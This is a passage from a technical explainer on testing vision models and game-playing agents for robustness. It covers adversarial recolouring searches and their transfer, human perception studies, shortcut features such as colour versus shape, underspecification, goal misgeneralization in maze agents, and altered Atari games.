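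Their results also show that a longer search fools the network more often. With one round of 50 random palettes per image, 51.6% of the images fooled the network used for the search. With ten rounds, 66.1% did, and when the program also fine-tuned the formula using the network's weights, 83.8% did. Going from one round to ten lowered the measured accuracy by more than 14 points, even though the permitted palettes stayed the same. A write-up should therefore give the number of tries, and ideally the accuracy after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of them, so that readers can check whether accuracy was still falling when the search stopped, which would mean it stopped too early.

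### Images made for one network and shown to another

Attackers often can't send a thousand queries to the system they want to fool. They can instead run the search on a substitute network and hope that the resulting images also fool the real one, which researchers call *transfer*. Yuan and colleagues compared how well the colour searches transfer, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table shows how often other networks gave wrong answers on images produced by searching on ResNet-18. DeiT-S is a transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters across it.

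| Search | ResNet-18 (used for the search) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Hue and saturation | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.3% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

The first row gives the error rates on unchanged photographs, which are the baseline for the other rows. DeiT-S got 5.8% wrong before any recolouring and 9.2% wrong with ColorFool, so the recolouring added only 3.4 points.

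All four searches produced error rates between 93% and 99% on the network they worked on, but their results on other networks differed greatly. ReColorAdv was the most successful on ResNet-18 and much weaker elsewhere, probably because its images are fitted closely to the details of that network. Natural Color Fool makes larger colour changes, and Yuan and colleagues attribute its lead on the other networks to this. Large colour changes seem to exploit weaknesses that many networks share.

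Transfer can also depend on which network the images were made with. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found that 59% of the images ColorFool made with ResNet-50 also changed the answer of AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Of the images made with AlexNet, 11% changed ResNet-50's answer. A tester who searches on a weak substitute could easily conclude that a stronger system is safe when a direct search would find images that it gets wrong. Testers who have access to the real system should search on it instead.

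### Whether people notice

Several of these papers describe their recoloured images as natural-looking, or even the changes as imperceptible, often on the evidence of an automatic score. Yuan and colleagues used a program that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality, and their recoloured images scored 4.94 against 5.03 for the originals. In the *ColorFool* experiments, recoloured images sometimes scored higher than the originals, so the program evidently doesn't measure whether somebody has altered a picture.

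In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether images had been altered. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and a short exercise in spotting altered pictures. The study covered three attacks that use diffusion image generators and three colour searches. The colour searches had 196 participants in total. One of these searches, cAdv, recolours parts of a picture with a network built to colour greyscale photographs. The last column gives the share of images for which the search fooled a ResNet-50 trained against small distortions.

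| Search | Real photographs | Recoloured photographs | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 0.92 | −1.06 | 14.2% |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.03 | −1.69 | 92.2% |

Fazlija and colleagues had decided to count differences of up to 0.2 as practically the same. The actual differences are between 2.0 and 2.7, so the claim that people don't notice clearly fails for these three searches. Natural Color Fool did best against the network and worst with people, although it ranked highly on most of the automatic measures. The study didn't include ReColorAdv or ColorFool.

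The study's participants were looking for alterations, and half of the pictures contained one, so the alterations were easier to notice than they would be in everyday life. Fazlija and colleagues add that a search may need more conspicuous colours against a hardened network than against an ordinary one.

Smaller changes can be much harder to see. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, keep every pixel's brightness the same and move only the colour information a tiny distance sideways, by a different amount at each point. This fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested. They then showed 77 people pairs of larger photographs, with no time limit. People judged the original and altered versions to be the same in 77.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% for pairs that were identical. Allowing for the identical pairs wrongly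 judged different, people noticed the change in roughly one case in nine. This is a rough figure because the experiment used only ten photographs. A lens or a swapped channel couldn't cause this change, because the shift varies from point to point.

The ratings in *SCOOTER* measure whether a photograph looks altered, not whether people misread it. Someone can be sure that a lizard is the wrong colour and still recognise it as a lizard. Visible recolouring is a serious drawback for an attacker whose images have to get past a human moderator, but it hardly matters for an unattended robot with a faulty camera, since nobody compares the picture with what it should look like. To test such a robot, the tester needs to know whether people still name the object correctly, and none of these studies measured that for the images their searches found.

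The hue-and-saturation search succeeded much less often in this study (14.2%) than against the hardened network in 2018 (about 90%). These figures can't show whether networks have improved, because Fazlija and colleagues used a different network and larger photographs from ImageNet, and included only images that showed a single object and that the network had classified correctly.

### Searching on a vision-language model

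These searches targeted image classifiers, most of them designs from before 2022, so their success rates are not a guide to current vision-language models. Fazlija and colleagues used one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only to judge whether images were real or modified. It rated 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour searches as modified and about 96% of the real photographs as real, so it can usually tell that something is wrong with the colours. This doesn't show whether it would still name the object correctly, just as a person who notices odd colours may or may not recognise the object.

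The 2018 search is easy to adapt because it needs only the model's answers. Including ColorBench's nine recoloured versions of each photograph in the search can lower a model's score on that benchmark but not raise it. The cost is manageable. Fazlija and colleagues put the price of one GPT-4o rating at about 0.17 US cents in June 2025. At that price, 1,000 tries on each of 500 photographs would cost at most about $830, and less in practice, because the search stops at the first wrong answer.

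Random variation in the answers is a bigger problem. Suppose a model gets a particular photograph wrong once in a thousand times, whatever its colours. A search with 1,000 tries then has a 63% chance of finding at least one false failure. If the model is wrong once in a hundred times, the search is almost certain to find one. The tester should therefore retest the original and each recoloured image that the search returns, perhaps twenty times each, and count a failure only if the model does clearly worse on the recoloured version.

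### From image files to cameras

All of these searches recolour stored image files. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that uniform colour changes may suit attacks on real objects or cameras, because noise in the scene can mask tiny changes to single pixels but not a broad shift of colour. They did not test this.

Success rates measured in software don't apply to a film on the lens, a small coloured sticker or a projected light. A film, like any tinted glass, can't rotate the hues by half a turn or produce most of the functions that ReColorAdv tries. A sticker on the lens adds a blurred tint to only part of the picture. Projected light adds to the light already there, so it is weak in sunshine. A film or sticker also stays the same for every image, whereas the searches pick new colours for each one, so their figures of 3% or 6% are much too pessimistic for a fixed film.

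To estimate the effect of films, a tester can search only over three gains between 0 and 1, one per channel, for the set with the lowest A(c). The lowest of many measured accuracies is low partly by chance, so it is better to choose the gains on one half of the images and measure the accuracy on the other half. Finally, the tester photographs the scenes again through a real filter that roughly matches the chosen gains. The camera's automatic white balance may cancel part of the tint, which would make the loss of accuracy smaller than in software.

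## Finding out which feature the system relies on

A drop in accuracy shows that something is wrong, but not which feature the system was using. A network that fails on negatives may have learned a rule about hue, or one about which side of an edge is darker. To find out, the tester uses images in which features that went together in the training data indicate different answers, and repeats the test on several copies of the system that differ only by chance.

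In the earlier surgical robot example, every cancer cell in the training images was dyed blue. If every healthy cell was undyed, the tester needs undyed cancer cells and blue healthy cells to separate the effect of colour from that of outline. The table shows when the robot fires under each of four rules it could have learned.

| Rule | Blue cancer cell | Undyed healthy cell | Undyed cancer cell | Blue healthy cell |
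|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | fires | – | – | fires |
| Outline | fires | – | fires | – |
| Both required | fires | – | – | – |
| Either is enough | fires | – | fires | fires |

All four rules give the same answers on the training images, and the tester needs both new combinations to tell them apart. A colour rule gives the same answers as a rule that requires both features when tested only on undyed cancer cells, and the same answers as a rule for which either feature is enough when tested only on blue healthy cells.

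### Digits with misleading colours

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on training methods, contains an example in which we can calculate in advance how well a system would score by relying on shape alone or colour alone. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The researchers gave a random quarter of the images the wrong label, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set.

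A colour-only rule therefore scores 80% and 90% on the two training sets and 10% on the test set. A shape-only rule scores 75% on all three. Combining the two cues doesn't help in training, because colour is right more often than shape when they disagree. The next table shows how often each cue gives the right label, assuming equally large training sets.

| Cue that gives the right label | Training sets together | Test set |
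|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Small networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images over ten runs. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were using something that was informative in training but misleading in the test. If every answer follows either shape or colour, and a network follows shape in a share s of the images where the two conflict, its test accuracy is 10% + 65% × s. A score of 17.1% then means that it followed shape in about 11% of those images. The training score is slightly above the 85% that a colour-only rule would get, presumably because the networks also memorised some images.

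Networks trained on greyscale versions of the same digits scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test, close to the 75% limit for using shape alone. So networks can learn the shape rule from these digits, but with ordinary training on the coloured versions they mostly learned the colour rule.

Even without a test set that reverses the colours, a tester could have seen a warning sign in the system's accuracy on the two training sets. A colour rule is ten points more accurate on one than on the other, while a shape rule is equally accurate on both. A more direct test is to swap red and green in every image and count how many answers change. All of them change if the system uses only colour, and none change if it uses only shape.

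These results don't show whether the networks learned colour because it was more reliable or because it was easier to learn. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a control that reverses the roles, so that colour's reliability stays constant while the digit's changes. The two problems are identical except for this swap, so any difference in the results must come from how the network processes colour and shape.

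### Three networks with the same accuracy

Two systems can also score the same on ordinary images while following different rules. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same small convolutional network design in three ways, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training images | Ordinary digits | Negative digits | Ordinary photographs | Negative photographs |
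|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Ordinary, plus negatives with the right labels | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary, plus negatives with shifted labels | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

For the last row, the researchers moved every negative's label up by one. They labelled a negative 3 as "4" and a negative 9 as "0". After training, the network gave the shifted label for 99.5% of new negative digits, which is why it got none of them right by the original labels.

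The network therefore scored 0% even though it can read negatives very well. To answer "4", it has to detect both the shape of the 3 and the reversed brightness. A table of its answers for each digit would show the pattern.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for shape. The experiment with shifted labels shows that a network can classify ordinary images accurately without one, but the labels are contrived, so it shows only what a network can learn. The network trained only on ordinary images is better evidence of what networks tend to learn. Its accuracy on negative digits was 28.3% with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network to a standard average and spread, and 12.2% without it.

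### Underspecification

Nothing in a training set of ordinary digits determines how a network should treat a negative. This is an example of *underspecification*, in which several rules fit the training data equally well and the one the network learns depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a fixed training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The three digit networks don't strictly meet this definition, because they were trained on different images.

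In a strict test, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

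| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed strongly | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightness changed strongly | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varies 24 times as much on pixelated ones. The researchers found no reliable correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on any of the corruptions, or between its accuracy on one corruption and on another. To find the copy that handles pixelated images best, a developer therefore has to test all of them on pixelated images. The larger network did better on average, but its copies differed more on images with changed contrast.

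Changing the camera had the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies differed more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that this wasn't just because the new camera's test set was smaller. In two of the copies, the match between predicted and actual risk was almost the same for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the new one.

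Colour was the better cue in training for the coloured digits, and the test scores of the ten runs had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so underspecification doesn't explain that result. If copies of a model disagree on changed images, the training data didn't determine which feature the model would use. If they all fail in the same way, the data may favour the wrong feature, or that feature may be easier to learn. A tester with only one finished model can't make this comparison, so the diagnosis applies only to that copy and needs repeating after any retraining.

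### The yellow line and the yellow gem

The most thorough study of whether a system relies on colour or shape started from a small maze experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. The agent learned by trial and error from the pixels on the screen and got a reward only for reaching the line. The researchers then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, but no yellow line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the only path to the gem passed through the red line.

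The agent seems to prefer colour to shape. Whether this also shows that it learned the wrong goal depends partly on whether the designer wanted it to seek lines or yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause and first found a problem with the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared completely about half of the time, and the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent often had no real choice, so the 89% is weaker evidence than it seems. Before testing which of two features a system relies on, a tester should check that both are visible in the image the system receives.

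The researchers then built a simpler version with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test each one on 1,000 new mazes per pair of objects.

One study measured both which object an agent chose and how many steps it took to get there. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object and an agent moving at random needs about 96, so the step count helps distinguish a competent agent with an unexpected preference from one that is lost. The study also found that an agent heading for one object walks over another by accident about 20% of the time, even if that other object is invisible, so choosing an object in 80% of trials already counts as a full preference.

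The first group consisted of 100 agents, all trained to reach a yellow line and differing only in the random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer find their way efficiently.

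Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the colour channels. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background through the red channel, the green channel or both. Training rewards all three equally. The table shows which objects are visible in each channel.

| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
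| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel goes to the gem rather than a red line because it can't see the red line. If the line is green, both objects are equally bright in that channel, and the line also has the familiar shape. So the same agent can appear to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other. The first group's mazes had textured backgrounds with an uneven mix of colours, which may explain why red and green lines gave such different results. When the researchers trained and tested 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two results were much more alike.

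One test of the explanation was whether agents that preferred a green line to a red one, which suggests use of the green channel, also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They did, with an R² of 0.56, so one preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the other. The green channel therefore probably explains much of the preference for the yellow gem, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so shape seems to have mattered to it as well.

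Another experiment fits the explanation even less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, so the researchers expected all the agents to behave alike. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly. The researchers say they can't explain this.

The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Some odd results are expected among so many agents, but each preference was measured over 1,000 mazes, so these are unlikely to be measurement errors. The random seed determined both the starting weights and the training mazes, so we don't know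 which produced the outliers.

Langosco and colleagues reported that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds. The later study found the same for the red line, so repeating the original test wouldn't have revealed how much the agents differed without a change of line colour. Finding rare outliers also takes many training runs. If one run in 500 produces an unusual agent, 100 runs have only an 18% chance of including one, and about 1,500 runs are needed for a 95% chance.

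### Tests that set texture against shape

Researchers have most often run this kind of conflict test with texture and shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and others used a program that transfers the style of one picture to another to produce images such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks mostly named the texture and people mostly named the shape. The result became very influential, and other researchers still use the 1,280 images as a standard test. Its score, called shape bias, is

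n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture.

The shape-bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels the network can choose from. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, on average 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. When the researchers restricted the labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels.

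*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the images. The texture has an advantage because it fills the background as well as the object, and it brings colours and pieces of outline with it. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time, rather than putting features in conflict, and measured what share of the original accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, and converted the images to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each. The table gives the results. CLIP is a network trained on images together with their captions.

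| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 pieces | Shuffled, 6 × 6 pieces | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relied mainly on local shape, the small parts of an object that the finer shuffle breaks up, and not on texture. But the comparison between smoothing and shuffling isn't quite fair, because by their own measurements smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could depend heavily on texture and still recognise objects with half of it left. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces.

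The feature a system relies on also depends on its task. Removing colour reduced accuracy only a little for everyday objects, but substantially on most of the medical image collections tested. Models for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the other models did.

Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate images of pure shapes and pure textures, with classes chosen so that people and networks could recognise them. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 in the old test and 0.49, or practically no preference, in the new one. Because each image contains only one of the two cues, the new test measures which cues a network can use, not which it follows when the two disagree. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each training method, which is weak support if those expectations are wrong.

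Adversarial training greatly increases the preference for shape on the old test but has no significant effect on the new one. In the hue-rotation experiment, the adversarially trained network had the highest shape score on the old test but lost the most accuracy when the colours changed. Given this discrepancy between the tests, its high score may partly reflect the way the old test works. Kihara and colleagues caution that a preference in a conflict test doesn't prove that a network relies on the preferred feature.

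The conflict test remains in use. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks mostly follow texture in its version of the test, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) asked vision-language models to name either the shape or the texture in conflict images. The wording of the question shifted the answers but did not fundamentally change which cue the models relied on. Because wording affects the answers, a tester should also try a neutral question, which in that study often gave results similar to asking for the shape.

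### Why heat maps are not enough

A heat map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most affect a system's output. It is quick to make, but it does not show which property of those pixels matters. The colour and shape of a yellow line occupy the same pixels, so a map could highlight the line whether the agent uses its shape or its green channel. The same is true of the coloured digits.

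Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use heat maps to explain game-playing agents. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on the maps, and only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. They then tested some of the explanations by changing the game.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map strongly highlighted a gap in the wall. This seemed to support the popular explanation that such agents aim at the gap. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the highlight did not move with the gap as it should have, so the original highlight evidently depended on the gap's position on the screen.

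In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, a saliency map highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, for example by fixing it or making it random. The agent played worse, and how much worse depended on the change, but the highlight on the score stayed about as strong. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, but it didn't show how, or which changes would do the most harm.

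Heat maps are more useful when the possible features are in different places, like a cow and the grass around it. If a map of an X-ray highlights the metal token that identifies the hospital, the tester can check whether the system relies on the token by pasting it onto X-rays from another hospital, removing it from the originals, and counting how many diagnoses change.

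## Testing game-playing agents and robots

A robot's movements affect what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next. If a robot reaches two centimetres too far to the left and knocks over a cup, its next image shows a cup lying on its side, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Small errors can therefore compound, as Wang, Rao and colleagues note in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026). If a task takes 100 actions and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the robot completes the task only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

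Errors can also cancel out. For example, a robot whose hand drifts to the left may correct this after the next image. Accuracy on single images can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how well the system performs a task. The tester should let the system act and count how often it completes the task.

### Matched episodes

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success or failure. To compare normal and changed images, the tester should run each episode once with each, starting with the same object positions and random seed. Otherwise, one condition may get easier starts by chance.

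*RoboCasa-Shift*, a robot evaluation, shows what the pairs add. Of 80 episodes, 59 succeeded under normal conditions and 57 under the strongest lighting change, so the light seems to have made almost no difference. Yet 18 episodes had a different outcome. If the losses and gains add up to 18 and differ by 2, there must have been 10 losses and 8 gains:

| | Success in changed light | Failure in changed light |
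|---|---|---|
| Success in normal light | 49 | 10 |
| Failure in normal light | 8 | 13 |

The light may not have caused all 18 changes, because outcomes can also vary between identical runs. If the robot and the simulator always repeat an unchanged episode exactly, the light must have altered all 18 outcomes. But many robot models choose their movements partly at random. If every episode had a 74% chance of success on each run, about 31 of the 80 pairs would differ even with no change of light. To measure this variation, the tester should also run the normal condition twice and count how many outcomes differ.

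Pairing the episodes also makes the estimate of the average loss more precise. With b losses and c gains in n pairs, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here the estimated loss is 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of about 10. Two unrelated sets of 80 episodes would have a margin of about 14. Even with pairing, the true loss could plausibly be 13 points, so 80 episodes aren't enough to conclude that the lighting is harmless.

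Under the middle level of camera change, successes fell from 59 to 44, so at least 15 episodes went from success to failure. If 8 others improved, the same number as under the lighting change, then 23 got worse. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the camera change almost certainly reduced successes.

The two episodes match only until the system acts differently in one of them. Researchers testing on Atari games often make the game repeat the previous action at random, with a probability of 0.25 in the study described next. The tester then has to use the same sequence of random repeats in both versions, and still needs many episodes.

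### Making old video games easier

Games are convenient for such tests because the tester can change a single rule or colour and keep everything else the same. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) did this for games from the Atari 2600 console, the most widely used test of agents that learn by trial and error. The games' source code isn't public, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to 0 turns every car black.

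The collection later grew to more than 224 variations of 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used some of them to test trained agents on games that were easier than the originals, or at least no harder. If an agent does worse in a game that people find easier, difficulty is an unlikely explanation, and the agent probably relied on something that the change removed.

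That argument requires evidence that people find the altered games easier. Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and gave each of them one of 15 games. Players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, spent 15 minutes playing it for a score, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The main text gives the number of players as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing actively or had technical problems.

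The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. They used different learning algorithms, and one, IMPALA, also had a more complex network. The table compares IMPALA and PPO, another common algorithm, with human players on six changes that affect more than colour. Each cell gives the score in the original game and then in the altered game.

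| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
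| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents generally did even worse.

To measure the loss, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of a player who presses buttons at random. If M is the agent's score, R the random player's score, and M′ and R′ the same scores in the altered game, the change is

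[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Subtracting the random player's score matters in Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. A random player gets 90 in the altered version, so Bowling still counts as one of the ten losses. But subtraction doesn't correct for a change in how many points each success earns. In Asterix, replacing the hero with his friend Obelix raised the random player's score from 219 to 2,063 and people's from 1,358 to 20,384. IMPALA's jump from 3,543 to 240,218 there is therefore weak evidence of how well it adapted, since some of the increase comes from the more generous scoring.

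Some of the human players' improvement may come from learning the game, because everyone played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice. Blüml and colleagues also told players about the change beforehand. Players read on Freeway's introductory page, for example, that all the cars would be stopped. Several of the gains are also uncertain because only eight or nine people played each game. In Kangaroo and Freeway, though, the 95% intervals for the two versions don't overlap, and practice alone is unlikely to explain gains of that size.

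People also started from low scores. In Breakout, they averaged 8 points, while IMPALA averaged 303. After a colour change, people scored 10 and IMPALA scored 76. IMPALA lost three quarters of its score but still scored more than seven times as high as people did.

### Recoloured games

Five of the variations change colours without changing the rules. The last column of the next table is for an agent that receives binary masks, which show where the objects are but not their colours.

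| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with object masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's own figure red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 278 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 33 |
| River Raid, different colour scheme | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 7,958 → 7,850 |

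The effect depends heavily on which object changes colour. PPO played just as well with red bricks but almost stopped scoring with a red paddle and ball. An agent has to follow the ball and paddle precisely, but it can return the ball without knowing much about the bricks. A tester who recoloured only the bricks would have judged PPO robust. Red bricks did hurt another agent, i-DQN, whose score fell from 259 to 103.

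In River Raid with the new colours, PPO and IMPALA both score less than a random player, which gets about 1,476. A score below random means that the agent still reacts to the picture, but in ways that lower its score, much like a classifier whose accuracy is far below chance.

Blüml and colleagues convert each frame to greyscale and shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels before passing it to the PPO agent, so a new colour reaches the agent only as a new brightness. PPO's collapse with the red ball is therefore a failure to cope with changed brightness, like that of the network trained on greyscale traffic signs. Testing whether an agent relies on hue requires an agent that receives colour images, and a new colour with the same greyscale value as the old one. For tests of either hue or brightness, the ball has to remain visible in the final 84-by-84 image, unlike the line in the maze experiment, which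 often disappeared.

In the human study, people played recoloured versions of Boxing and Breakout about as well as before, with averages of −2.8 and −0.9 in Boxing. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, so there is no sign that the colours made the games easier or harder for them.

### Changed rules

Agents that received objects instead of pixels were largely insensitive to new colours, as the table suggests, but many still failed when the rules changed. The score of the agent with binary masks fell from 33 to 0 in Freeway with stopped cars, from 290 to 4 in Frostbite with still ice floes, and from 8,425 to 0 in Kangaroo without enemies. SCoBots, which chose their actions with decision trees, did best among the object-based agents, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

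The agent is insensitive to colour partly because it gets its objects from OCAtari, software described by Delfosse and colleagues. OCAtari works out the objects from the console's memory, where a new colour doesn't alter an object's position. A robot must instead find the objects in its camera images. The network that does this might fail on a negative, so the Atari results don't carry over to a robot just because it has an object detector in front of its controller.

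Even a simple rule change can have opposite effects depending on its details. In two versions of Freeway, every car stands still. In the version in the table above, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA 35. In the other, which stops the cars at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. Someone who tested only one version would be misled about which agent handles stopped cars better. A tester should try several variations of the same kind before saying that an agent can or can't handle that kind of change.

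Agents scored 0 in the modified Kangaroo because removing the monkeys removed their source of points. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues write that their PPO agents had not learned to reach the end of the level because they had never observed a reward for it during training. A PPO agent that the researchers trained from scratch without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0, while people scored 12,200. The same algorithm couldn't learn the easier game within 10 million frames, so the 0 doesn't only measure how badly an agent adapts.

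When there is time, it is worth training a second agent on the altered game as a control. In a version of Freeway with cars of a single colour, PPO scored 24.6 after training on the original game and 32.7 after training on the altered one. As with the Aibo robots' colour tables, the loss came from the mismatch between training and test conditions, not from missing information.

### A Pong agent that follows its opponent

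In Pong, an agent can learn to play well for the wrong reason. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and this works almost every time in training.

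To break the link, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball until the agent hit it back. This should, if anything, make the game easier. A PPO agent trained on the original game won that game by an average of 16.0 points but lost the altered version by 12.6. Another agent, trained on the altered version, won it by 18.1, so the game was still winnable. Delfosse and colleagues also cite earlier work in which hiding the opponent had the same effect.

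Heat maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Someone looking at one would assume that the agent tracked both the ball and its opponent.

A colour test would not have revealed the problem either. In a negative of Pong, the opponent's paddle still follows the ball, so an agent that had learned to cope with negatives could keep using the paddle as its guide. Colour changes can only expose shortcuts that involve colour or brightness. To find other shortcuts, the tester has to separate things that always move or appear together in training.

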